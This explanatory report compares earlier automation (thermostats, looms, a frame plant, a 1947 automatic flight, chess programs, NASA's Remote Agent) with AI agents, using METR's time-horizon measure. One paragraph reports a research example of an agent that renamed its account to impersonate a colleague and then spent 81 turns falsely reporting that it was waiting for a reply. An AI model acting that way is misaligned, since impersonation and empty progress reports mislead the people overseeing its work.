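# Earlier automation as a precedent for AI on long tasks, and what is new about learned systems

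## What control systems, assembly lines and learned systems are

Automation means having a machine do work that a person did before. It is much older than computing, and many automated machines run unattended for long periods. A thermostat can regulate the heating of a house for years. More recently, engineers have built AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text) that receive a goal and a set of tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and choose their own steps. When an agent completes a programming task that would take a skilled person a day, it makes the news. Coast FM's report *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) opens with the remark that the technology world can seem to follow every update of a single graph of AI progress closely.

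A day is far shorter than the thermostat's years, but the two durations measure different things. Anyone who uses the history of automation as a guide to AI on long tasks has to keep them apart.

### Control systems

A control system measures a quantity, compares it with a set value and acts to reduce the difference. The simplest thermostat does this with a switch that turns the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. It works through a feedback loop, in which the heater changes the room's temperature and the next temperature measurement determines what the heater does. If someone opens a window and the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns the heater on, so nobody has to report the window or predict the weather.

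Industrial controllers often replace the switch with a graded response. A very common rule is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula:

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

Here *e(t)* is the error at time *t* (the set value minus the measured value), and *u(t)* is the controller's output, such as the power of a heater. The three *K*s are constants that an engineer tunes.

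Suppose a room loses 100 watts for every degree it is warmer than the air outside. If it is 0 °C outdoors and the set value is 20 °C, holding the room at the set value takes 2,000 watts. With a controller that has only the proportional term, and *K_p* at 400 watts per degree, the room settles at 16 °C. The error is then 4 degrees, so the heater delivers 4 × 400 = 1,600 watts, which matches the 16 × 100 = 1,600 watts the room loses. A larger *K_p* would reduce the error but not eliminate it, because at zero error this controller would deliver no heat.

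The integral term can bring the room to 20 °C because it adds up the error over time, so its output keeps climbing for as long as the room is too cold. Let *K_i* be 200 watts per degree-hour, and let *K_d* be 100 watts for each degree per hour. Suppose the room is at 18 °C and warming by 1 degree an hour, with 6 degree-hours of accumulated error. The proportional term contributes 800 watts and the integral term 1,200, while the derivative term subtracts 100 because the error is shrinking. The total of 1,900 watts exceeds the 1,800 that the room is losing, so the room keeps warming. It settles at 20 °C once the accumulated error reaches 10 degree-hours. The integral term then supplies all 2,000 watts, and the other terms are zero.

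A loop like this holds the room at its set temperature through any cold spell that the heater is strong enough to match. But it measures only one number and adjusts only one. If the sensor falls behind a radiator, the formula keeps producing outputs and cannot detect that the temperature it is controlling is no longer the room's.

### Assembly lines

An assembly line achieves long runs differently, by removing variation before the work begins. Manufacturers first had to make parts interchangeable, with every copy accurate enough to fit any product. Without interchangeable parts, a fitter has to judge how much to file off each piece to make it fit its neighbours. Interchangeable parts move that judgement from the assembly shop to the people who decide how far a part may deviate from its nominal size.

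The manufacturer then divides the assembly into short operations and gives each one to a station. Suppose a product needs 60 minutes of work, spread evenly over 60 stations. Each unit still takes an hour to pass down the line, but a finished one comes off the end every minute, and each station repeats the same minute of work all day. Because the order never changes, station 31 always receives the product in the state station 30 leaves it, and whoever works there doesn't need to know anything about the product's history.

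People can do all the work on an assembly line by hand, so the line is not yet automation in the strict sense, but it makes the work easier to automate. Once an operation is short and always starts from the same state, an engineer can write out every movement in advance (specification) and build a fixed-sequence machine that repeats them. The designers have then made all the decisions before the line produces its first unit.

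### Automation and autonomy

Real factories mix feedback with fixed sequences. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a welding robot. Engineers don't program its exact motor commands in advance, because precise welding often needs feedback control. But they design the robot and its workspace together to create a structured environment, one in which the robot meets only situations they have planned for. They also build in responses to the variation that remains. When something unexpected happens, human supervisors step in and restore normal operation.

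Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a narrower category within automation. It covers machines that must actively decide what to do because nobody could list in advance everything they would meet. Their examples include self-driving cars and delivery robots. The distinction depends on how much the designers can assume about the machine's surroundings, not on how long it runs. A welding robot may well work unattended for longer than a delivery robot.

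One machine can also combine several of these methods. In the textbook's example of a small drone, a flight controller runs at about 200 cycles a second, a planner revises the drone's path about 10 times a second, and object-detection software processes about 30 camera images a second. The flight controller is a feedback loop, like the heating example. Engineers now commonly use learned systems for object detection.

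### Learned systems

A learned system acquires its behaviour through training on data or through trial and error, rather than from an engineer who writes it down. Training needs a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and an objective, which is a way of scoring the model's output. For each example, the model produces an output and a program computes the score. An algorithm then works out which way a small change to each parameter would improve the score, and makes those changes. Large language models have billions of parameters, and their training repeats this cycle over enormous quantities of text.

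A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and it scores well if it gave a high probability to the word that actually followed. Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and training makes the steps of successful attempts more probable. The engineer's job therefore shifts from specifying how to reach a result to checking whether the result is right. To train a model to write software, for example, developers need tests that show whether a program works, but not instructions for writing it. The method is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports this limit, citing MIT Technology Review.

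The boundary between control systems and learned systems is somewhat blurred, since a PID controller also has adjustable numbers, and software can tune them. But the heating controller has only three such numbers, and an engineer can explain what each one does. Nobody can predict how a language model will behave in an unfamiliar situation by reading its parameters. Its developers know the objective and the training procedure, but they learn most of what else they know about its behavior by testing it.

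Like a control system, an AI agent works in a feedback loop, in which it acts, reads the result and chooses its next action. If a program it has written crashes, the error message becomes part of its input. Unlike with a control system, no engineer chose in advance the rule that leads from that message to the next attempt.

### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit institute in Berkeley, California, publishes the graph that attracts so much attention. According to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR measures the length of tasks because agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

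In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes 8 hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks. For each task they took the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating the result. AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and an automatic scoring system marked each attempt as a success or a failure.

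To these results the researchers fit a curve for each agent:

$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The symbol *t* stands for the human time of the task. The fitting procedure finds *h* and *β*, and *β* describes how steeply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function *σ* turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task's human time equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and *σ*(0) is exactly one half. So *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve in terms of log-odds:

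$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

At *p* = ½ the left side is zero, which gives a horizon of $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

As a hypothetical example, an agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours and a *β* of 0.6 (using base-2 logarithms) would have a 77% chance of completing a 30-minute task and a 23% chance of completing an 8-hour one. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar ratio in their data.

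A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

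The human timings are a weak point of the method. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks in METR's later, enlarged suite use an expert's estimate instead of measured times. In a pseudonymous forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) objects that METR treats each human time as exactly known and leaves out the attempts at which people failed. When ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data with the failures counted, the horizons rose by 28–47%. The choice of people makes an even larger difference. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. METR therefore advises reading its durations as the time a newcomer would need, such as a new hire or a freelancer.

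Making a task ten times as long for humans does not always make it harder for AI systems by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30, so an advance from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The measure is also still changing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* in November 2026, and Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

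Two clarifications from METR matter most for a comparison with older machines. First, the time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Second, METR defines a task as a coherent, self-contained unit of work that nobody could trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

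### Unattended time, human time and dependent decisions

Three measures of length make it easier to compare the thermostat and the programming agent. Unattended running time is how long a machine works before a person must step in. Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need to do the same work, and METR's horizon is one such measure. The number of dependent decisions is how many choices within one task depend on earlier results and were not fixed in advance.

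A thermostat runs unattended for years. By METR's rule about splitting, though, its work is a task of a few seconds (read the temperature, set the heater) that it repeats. It makes no dependent decisions. A PID controller does retain some information about the past in its accumulated error, but an engineer decided in advance how it would use that number.

| Case | Unattended running time | Human-equivalent time | Dependent decisions |
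|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Years | Seconds, repeated | None |
| Fixed-sequence machine at one station | A shift or longer | About a minute, repeated | None |
| Agent on 1,000 separate one-hour problems | Depends on speed and on how many run in parallel | One hour, 1,000 times | Only those within each problem |
| Agent on one day-long programming task | Often much less than a day | About 8 hours | Potentially many |

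This report uses this division to compare old machines with new ones, but it is not a standard one. Recent research on agents supports its parts. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones for under $200 on a website has an intrinsic horizon of 8, however many clicks a particular agent needs. An agent that spends 50 actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part has not done a long task. The paper has a separate count for nested sub-goals and branches. A plain sequence of steps scores 1, and a task that requires checking a condition, following one of two plans and merging the results scores 3. This is close to counting dependent decisions, although a task without branches, such as debugging, can contain them too.

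Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, similarly distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but the only changes it made outside the agent were the new account name and the misdirected message. The paper treats human-equivalent duration as a separate measure of how demanding a task is. Both papers deal only with AI agents, so applying their distinctions to thermostats and production lines is an inference.

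The number of dependent decisions is the hardest of these lengths to count. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview, Rein, who co-wrote the METR paper, said that the number of actions a task requires is one intuition behind the time horizon, but that it is difficult to pin down and probably harder to estimate than human time. A task that takes people a long time may not require many actions. One of METR's long tasks requires finding two inputs that produce the same output from a modified version of an old hashing algorithm (a function that condenses data into a short code), and Rein thought it drew more on expertise than on a long series of actions.

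## How long earlier machines worked alone, and on what

Machines could work for long stretches without a person well before electronics. Weber (2021), in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum, describes a water clock that Ctesibius of Alexandria designed in the third century BC. Its float valve, like the one in a modern toilet, is considered by many people to be the first feedback mechanism. By the eleventh century, clockwork was playing melodies on church bells, using pegs on a turning cylinder to set the order of the notes. The makers of both devices had settled everything beforehand, since the valve kept one water level and the pegs held one tune.

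### Looms

A power loom repeats a short cycle. It opens a gap between the lengthwise threads, sends a shuttle through with the crosswise thread, and packs that thread against the finished cloth. It needs a person when a thread breaks or the bobbin in the shuttle runs out.

The National Park Service describes two additions that lengthened the time between these interruptions. Drop wires stop the loom when a lengthwise thread breaks, so it doesn't weave yards of defective cloth. A battery holds full bobbins and swaps one in for an empty bobbin while the loom keeps running. Both devices allowed one weaver to look after many more looms.

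The number of looms per weaver therefore roughly indicates how long each loom ran alone. According to *Genesis of the Power Loom* (1903), a skilful American weaver managed five fast looms when making gingham, and eight or ten when making common sheeting in a mill at Fall River, Massachusetts. Suppose a weaver with *n* looms is always busy, no loom has to wait, and each interruption takes *m* minutes to fix. Each loom then gets *m* minutes of attention in every *nm* minutes and runs alone for the other (*n* − 1)*m*. If each interruption takes one minute, a loom runs alone for about nine minutes at a time when the weaver has ten looms, and about four when the weaver has five. Actual runs were longer if the weaver had time to spare.

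This estimate is crude. The same paper reports, from hearsay, that English weavers never ran more than four looms. If English mills had similar machines, custom or the type of cloth must also have affected how many looms each weaver ran.

Some looms also wove elaborate patterns. Weber traces these looms back to Basile Bouchon's loom of 1725, which stored its pattern on punched paper tape, and to Jacquard's later version, which used punched cards sewn together. A patterned cloth can need thousands of different rows, but weaving them involved no dependent decisions, because whoever punched the cards had already chosen every row.

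### The automatic frame plant

Ford's moving assembly line, which began building car chassis in 1913, greatly reduced assembly time. But it never ran unattended, because workers did the assembly by hand.

The A. O. Smith Corporation of Milwaukee automated the operations involved in making car frames. Its plant started production on 23 May 1921 and ran until 24 June 1958, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *#37 A. O. Smith Automatic Frame Plant*. The plant could finish a frame in under six seconds and produce 10,000 a day. Time's *Corporations* reports that the machinery took six years and $8 million to develop, and that each frame required 552 operations.

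The sources disagree about how long each frame took. ASME gives 40 minutes for assembling more than 125 parts, while Time gives 90 minutes for all 552 operations. The shorter figure may cover only part of the process. The plant finished a frame every six seconds, so if each one took 90 minutes, about 900 frames would have been in the plant at once.

The older manual method allows a rough estimate of the human-equivalent time. Assembly's *Then & Now* reports that the company had needed 2,000 operators to make 3,000 frames a day. Each frame therefore took two-thirds of one operator's working day, or a little over five hours if a shift lasted eight. Divided among 552 operations, that is roughly 35 seconds each. This assumes that the manual method involved the same operations, which may not be exactly right.

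The plant always had workers. About 30 years after it opened, Time reported that 75 men operated it. A photograph caption in Invention & Technology's *A.O. Smith Corporation* describes one man on a bridge controlling the entire line, so the others presumably fed and tended the machines.

Employees also needed 6 to 12 hours to change the dies and reset the tools whenever the plant switched to a different frame, according to Assembly. People made all the choices about shape and sequence during these pauses or in the years of design before them. While the plant ran, nothing about the next frame depended on how the last one had turned out.

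### Process control

Steelworks and chemical plants automated differently, because much of their work consists of keeping a quantity steady. Weber describes how, from the 1950s onward, sensors and automatic controllers took over jobs such as measuring the temperature of molten steel or the acidity of a chemical process. The first systems used analogue computers and electromechanical devices, and by the 1970s most used digital computers.

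A continuous plant can run day and night for months between planned shutdowns, with operators watching from a control room. Its controllers make an enormous number of corrections in that time, but by the three measures of length, each controller is comparable to a thermostat working on a larger scale.

### Bright's levels of mechanisation

James Bright, who studied automated factories at Harvard Business School in the 1950s, also wanted a way to compare such machines. In *Myths and Fallacies of Automation* (1957), he argued that there was no such thing as an "automatic" factory, only degrees of automation. The Milwaukee plant, with its 75 operators, fits this description.

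*Automation and management* (Bright, 1958) divides production technology into 17 levels. The lowest are work by hand and work with hand tools, followed by powered tools and then machines that run through a fixed cycle or programme. Machines at higher levels measure something about the work and signal the result, and those above them respond to the measurement. Machines at the highest levels correct their own performance during operation or anticipate the adjustment they will need. Bright rated each operation in a factory separately, so a single production line could have machines at many levels.

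The scale ranks machines by whether their control comes from a person, a fixed programme or a measurement, not by the length of their tasks. A frame plant with hundreds of coordinated operations can rank below a simple temperature controller, because the controller corrects itself while it works. The scale has no separate level for a machine that composes a long series of steps to reach a goal, and a factory in 1958 had little use for such a level.

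### Across the Atlantic in 1947

Unlike weaving or making frames, a flight can't be divided into pieces that separate people do at the same time. On 21 September 1947 an American C-54, a four-engined military transport, took off automatically from Stephenville in Newfoundland and landed at Brize Norton in England. *Navigation in Automatic Flight* (1948) puts the flight at 12 hours and 5 minutes and reports that neither the pilot nor the navigator interfered with the automatic equipment.

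The New Zealand Press Association gave the duration as 10 hours and 15 minutes, while Time's *Science* gave it as about ten hours. The longer figure has better support because the Air Force magazine *Flying Safety* also printed it. This Day in Aviation's *1 September 1947* reproduces much of the magazine's article, including a description of how the controller worked.

A pilot lined the aircraft up on the runway and pressed a button for the destination. The controller raised the landing gear at 50 feet and the flaps at 1,000, and adjusted the engines for a continuous climb to cruising altitude. It then flew each leg on a preset magnetic heading until a mileage counter reached a preset distance. After the last leg it steered toward a chosen radio station. There it lowered the wheels and flaps and circled down at 500 feet a minute to 2,000 feet, where it picked up the radio beam that slopes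 down to the runway and followed it to the ground. Captain Thomas Wells, the copilot on the Atlantic flight, admitted that some of the system's landings were hard.

The navigation equipment was modest. *Navigation in Automatic Flight* lists three heading selectors, two air logs and a radio compass that switched between preselected frequencies. An air log measures distance through the air rather than over the ground, so wind would have carried the aircraft away from the position the logs implied. Homing on a radio signal could remove that error. According to the New Zealand Press Association, which cited the American embassy in London, one ship provided a beam for the first part of the crossing and a second ship took over in mid-ocean. A transmitter on a lorry at Brize Norton guided the aircraft in. For navigation, the organisers had made a corridor across the Atlantic into a structured environment.

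The C-54 carried fourteen passengers and crew, by Time's count, and they could have taken the controls. The Soviet shuttle Buran had no one on board when it flew in November 1988. It orbited twice and landed on a runway after a little over three hours. Its landing was much harder than the C-54's because it came down as a glider and could not go round for a second attempt. Buran's computers still applied guidance rules that engineers had written before launch, using measurements of its position and speed much as the C-54's controller used its altimeter and mileage counters.

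### A year of one-minute cycles and a twelve-hour flight

The C-54 makes a useful comparison with a production line. A hypothetical machine on the line might repeat a one-minute operation day and night for a year, but a person would also need a minute to do it once.

In a year of unattended running, the production machine completes 365 × 24 × 60 = 525,600 one-minute cycles. The flight lasted 725 minutes, so the machine runs unattended for about 725 times as long. But the machine's task lasts only one minute, so the flight's task is 725 times as long as the machine's. The two ratios match because of the numbers chosen, but the reversal shows that a ranking can depend completely on whether we compare running time or task length.

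By METR's rule about splitting, the machine's year of work is a one-minute task, because 525,600 people could each do one cycle at the same moment. An Atlantic crossing can't be split this way, because nobody can fly the last hour until somebody has flown the first. The machine has still done 8,760 hours of human work, more than four years at 2,000 hours a year, and for an employer that may be the figure that counts.

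They barely differ on the third measure, dependent decisions. The machine makes none. The flight went through perhaps a dozen changes of stage, such as the end of the climb or the start of the descent, and each one happened when an instrument reached a value that somebody had set before take-off. The controller's actions depended on what had happened earlier in the flight, but the rule connecting those actions to earlier events was complete before the engines started.

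The flight's twelve hours also came mainly from the width of the ocean and the speed of the aircraft. A jet would cover the same route in about half the time, but the task would be no easier to automate. Human time in METR's tests is meant to indicate how hard a task is, but for a long cruise at a fixed heading it mostly reflects the distance.

### Calculation

Computers greatly widened the gap between how long a machine ran and how long a person would need to do the same work. Solving a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns by elimination takes roughly 2*n*³/3 arithmetic operations, or about 144,000 for 60 equations. A person with a desk calculator who spent 30 seconds on each operation, including writing down the result, would need 1,200 hours, or 30 weeks of full-time work. A computer performing 10,000 operations a second, a speed commercial machines had reached by about 1960,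 would finish in under 15 seconds.

Solving a set of linear equations is a connected task too. The program has to eliminate the first unknown before it can eliminate the second, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. Many programs also inspect the intermediate numbers to choose which equation to use next, because a poor choice lets rounding errors grow. But the programmer has written the rule for this choice (use the equation with the largest coefficient), and a clerk could follow it without understanding the problem, so it isn't a dependent decision in the sense that matters here. Compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, also follow rules that their developers have written out, though translating a large program by hand could take months.

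### Chess

Chess programs are harder to classify. A program chooses each move after its opponent's reply, and no engineer has chosen that move in advance. In a 40-move game it makes 40 choices, and each one affects the positions it faces later.

A typical program of the early 1990s made these choices by searching. It generated its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It then scored the positions at the end of each line with a formula that its programmers had largely written by hand, counting such things as pieces and the safety of the king. Working backwards, it gave each position *s* a value:

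$$V(s) = \max_{a}\,\min_{b}\,V(s_{ab})$$

Here *a* is one of the program's moves, *b* is one of the opponent's replies, and $s_{ab}$ is the position after both. The program picks the move whose worst outcome is best. With 30 legal moves per turn, two moves by each side give 810,000 lines of play, and three give 729 million. The programmers could not have reviewed all those positions or specified a reply to each.

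Epoch AI, a research institute, has used chess to show how strongly a time horizon depends on the tasks used to measure it. It cites an analysis by Tamay Besiroglu, who asked what METR's method would have found if applied to chess alone. The chess programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, which would have been an absurd forecast of what AI in general could do at the time. For today's chess programs, the analysis gives horizons of decades. Epoch AI thinks this is probably wrong, although nobody has evidence about how people would play if they had decades for a game.

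Epoch AI acknowledges that converting playing strength to human time is speculative, and a hypothetical example shows why. Chess players have Elo ratings, which are used to predict who will win. Suppose a person plays a game in 2 hours and gains 70 rating points each time that time doubles. To match a program rated 350 points higher, the person would need five doublings, or 2 × 2⁵ = 64 hours. For a gap of 700 points, the person would need 2,048 hours, about a working year. The result changes greatly with small changes in the assumed gain per doubling, and it also depends heavily on the assumption that extra time never stops helping.

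By any reasonable conversion, strong chess programs played better than ordinary players could with many hours of thought, and they did so through a long series of choices that nobody had fixed in advance. The same programs could not have written a letter. Their designers had the advantage of working on a game with complete rules, no hidden information, and a short list of possible moves at each turn.

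### Remote Agent

In 1999 NASA tested a program that made plans for Deep Space 1, a probe it had launched the year before to try out new technologies. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000), in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, describe the test as the first time an artificially intelligent agent controlled a NASA spacecraft.

Spacecraft normally follow detailed, time-ordered sequences of commands. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues (1999), in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, explain that a large and highly skilled ground team writes these sequences and checks them against every known constraint. For the experiment, Remote Agent instead received only two goals: to spend an hour a day working out the probe's orbit, and to run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

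Remote Agent was not a learned system. In *Remote Agent Experiment*, Bernard, Gamble and colleagues describe how engineers wrote a model of the spacecraft by hand, as a set of facts and constraints. For instance, thrusting required 2,416 watts and a constant direction, the engine had to be on standby immediately before and after, and the camera could not take pictures during thrust. General-purpose search software then used the model to build a plan.

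To work out its orbit, the probe had to photograph asteroids whose positions were known. The planner therefore had to add camera activities, each of which required a turn to point the camera at the asteroid. The turns took time and had to fit around the periods of thrust. When a choice led to a conflict it couldn't resolve, the planner went back and tried another. It took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan on the probe's slow processor. A second program broke the plan down into individual commands. A third, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with the model to work out whether a component had failed.

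A real fault might not occur during the test, so the team simulated several by feeding Remote Agent false sensor readings. In the first, the camera's power switch appeared to be stuck on. Remote Agent could not turn the camera off, so it replaced its plan with one that left the camera on. Later the team simulated a sensor failure. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission, reports in *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* that the software correctly concluded that the sensor had failed, not the device it monitored. In another test, the software inferred from an error in the probe's orientation that one of two thruster valves was stuck, and switched to a control mode that would work whichever valve it was.

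Remote Agent's main run began on 17 May and was meant to last two days. The team stopped it after about 20 hours, when they noticed that the software had stalled. A six-hour run on 21 May completed the remaining tests. Remote Agent had operated for most of a day without a person choosing its actions, although its developers watched the telemetry around the clock.

#### How much Remote Agent decided

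The first run gave good evidence that the engineers had not fixed the plans in advance. When it began, the planner's search took a different route than it had in rehearsal the day before. The team later discovered that the file of target asteroids on the probe differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had solved a slightly different problem and still produced a correct plan.

The engineers also could not have listed every case. Livingstone's model included 12 switches, each with seven modes, such as on, off and stuck on. Those switches alone allow nearly 14 billion (7¹²) combinations. Testing the planner raised the same difficulty, because a fault could force it to make a new plan at any of the 172,800 seconds in the two-day run. Bernard and colleagues identified 25 times at which the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at or around them. From the results, they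 estimated that the planner would fail to find a plan for about 0.5% of possible starting times.

Bernard and colleagues wrote that Remote Agent's behaviour was "not qualitatively different" from conventional fault protection or attitude control, since those systems also issue commands based on the spacecraft's current state. Engineers could predict its behaviour within certain bounds and gain confidence in it through testing. The comparison was partly meant to reassure mission managers, who had to be willing to fly the software, but it also describes the feedback loop fairly. However, unlike an attitude controller, which applies one formula to one error, Remote Agent had to find a sequence of activities in which each restricted the others.

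The same report ranks six levels of autonomy by how much of the plan people supply, which Bright's scale did not measure. At the second level the ground team writes a complete sequence of commands, at the third it writes a plan that the software carries out, and at the sixth it supplies only goals. Remote Agent ran at the sixth level, but only for a small part of the spacecraft's work. Engineers had modelled just the subsystems and faults the experiment needed, and conventional software handled the rest.

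### The machines by the three lengths

The values below combine recorded figures with estimates. The times for the loom and the frame plant come from the calculations above. Nobody appears to have timed people on Remote Agent's planning problem, so its human-equivalent time is a guess based on the type of work.

| Machine | Unattended running time | Human-equivalent time | Dependent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
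| Automatic loom, about 1900 | Minutes between interruptions | Seconds, repeated | None |
| Ford's chassis line, 1913 | None, since workers did the assembly | Short operations, repeated | None by machine |
| A. O. Smith frame plant, 1921–1958 | Long runs, but with attendants | About 35 seconds an operation, or 5 hours a frame | None |
| Process controller, from the 1950s | Months, with operators on watch | Seconds, repeated | None |
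| C-54 flight, 1947 | 12 hours 5 minutes, with a crew on board | About 12 hours | None beyond preset rules |
| Buran flight, 1988 | A little over 3 hours | About 3 hours | Few or none beyond preset rules |
| Solving 60 linear equations, about 1960 | Seconds | About 30 weeks | None beyond preset rules |
| Chess program, early 1990s | A game of a few hours | Hours or days, by a speculative conversion | About 40 a game |
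| Remote Agent, 1999 | About 20 hours, then 6 | Probably hours or days of planning | Many, within a hand-written model |

Machines reached long running times and long human-equivalent times early. Factory machines and controllers ran for long periods by repeating short operations. By 1947 the C-54 had completed a connected task lasting half a day, and by about 1960 a computer could do a connected calculation that would have taken a person months. A forecaster who looked only at these two measures could reasonably conclude that machines had mastered long tasks decades before language models existed.

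The last column is mostly empty until the final two rows. The engineers who built the machines in the earlier rows had either removed the need for choices, as in the frame plant, or written a rule for each choice that remained. This also explains why the human-equivalent times grew so easily. Once a rule covers every step, a longer task needs only more steps, and extra steps are easy for a machine.

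Chess programs and Remote Agent made long chains of decisions before modern AI. Their choices count as decisions even though programmers had written the search procedure and every choice followed from rules fixed in advance. A trained language model also runs on fixed parameters, so excluding the earlier programs on that ground would exclude the model's choices too. It is more useful to ask whether anyone had worked out the particular choice, or a rule simple enough to give it directly, before the run. Someone had done so for the C-54, but not for a chess program's thirtieth move or for Remote Agent's plan after the camera switch failed.

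In both cases, people had given the program a description of everything it could encounter. The rules of chess fill a few pages and never change. Remote Agent's description took far more work. Its developers filed 580 problem reports in two years. Of the reports about the planner, about 45% concerned the model of the spacecraft and fewer than 10% concerned the search software. Engineers could have reused the search software unchanged on another spacecraft, but they would have had to write a new model for each mission.

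## The case that AI continues earlier automation

One view is that computing has for decades reduced the effort of preparing a machine for a new job, such as Remote Agent's next mission, and that language models are the latest step. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

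Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over several decades, but they reject treating it as something like "a separate species". The name "AI as normal technology" has still caused confusion. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word if AI will eventually substitute for people in much of what they do, even if this happens gradually. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

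### Invention, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor describe progress in computing as a ladder of generality, where each rung reduces the work programmers must do to get a computer to perform a new task. Machine learning was one rung, because programmers could collect examples of a task instead of working out its logic. Large language models are another, and they have made it fairly easy to build a translation program, for instance. On this account, learned systems are a big advance, but they continue a progression that began with the first programmable machines.

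The ladder describes methods, and the essay mainly argues that better methods change the economy only after several slower steps. Companies have to turn a method into products, people and firms have to adopt those products, and their use has to spread, often with changes to how firms work (diffusion). In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrates the sequence with programming. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and individuals who create simple apps with AI are early adopters.

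Games and driving show why these steps can run at different speeds. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Each round of games improved the program, which then produced better games to learn from. Self-driving cars have improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous, and developers could make each round only somewhat more ambitious than the last.

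Tests can also miss serious faults. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it partly relied on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Even where mistakes do little harm, other obstacles remain. Organisations never write down much of what they know, so developers may have to repeat the learning loop in each industry or even each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor use electrification as their model. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which took decades.

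One objection is that AI might clear these obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that people who expect rapid diffusion think a very capable system could learn on the job, adapt to each organisation and solve the problems of its own deployment. Electric motors, by contrast, could not redesign the factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits are external to AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. Their reply is convincing for drug trials, which need patients and a regulator's approval, but less so for work that people do entirely on computers, where a firm can often try out an agent without asking anyone's permission.

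### People as supervisors

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that as AI takes over tasks, people will spend more of their work controlling it and specifying what it should do. They cite factory work as a precedent. Most jobs were manual before the Industrial Revolution, but factory workers today monitor assembly lines, program robots and respond to breakdowns. The weaver with ten looms and the 75 men at the Milwaukee frame plant fit this pattern.

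The sociologist Karen Levy points out that truck drivers also inspect and repair their vehicles, secure loads, deal with customers and complete paperwork. She expects highway driving to be automated well before these other tasks. Automation can still eliminate whole occupations. Weber lists telephone operators, meter readers and bus conductors among the workers whose absence hardly anyone notices now.

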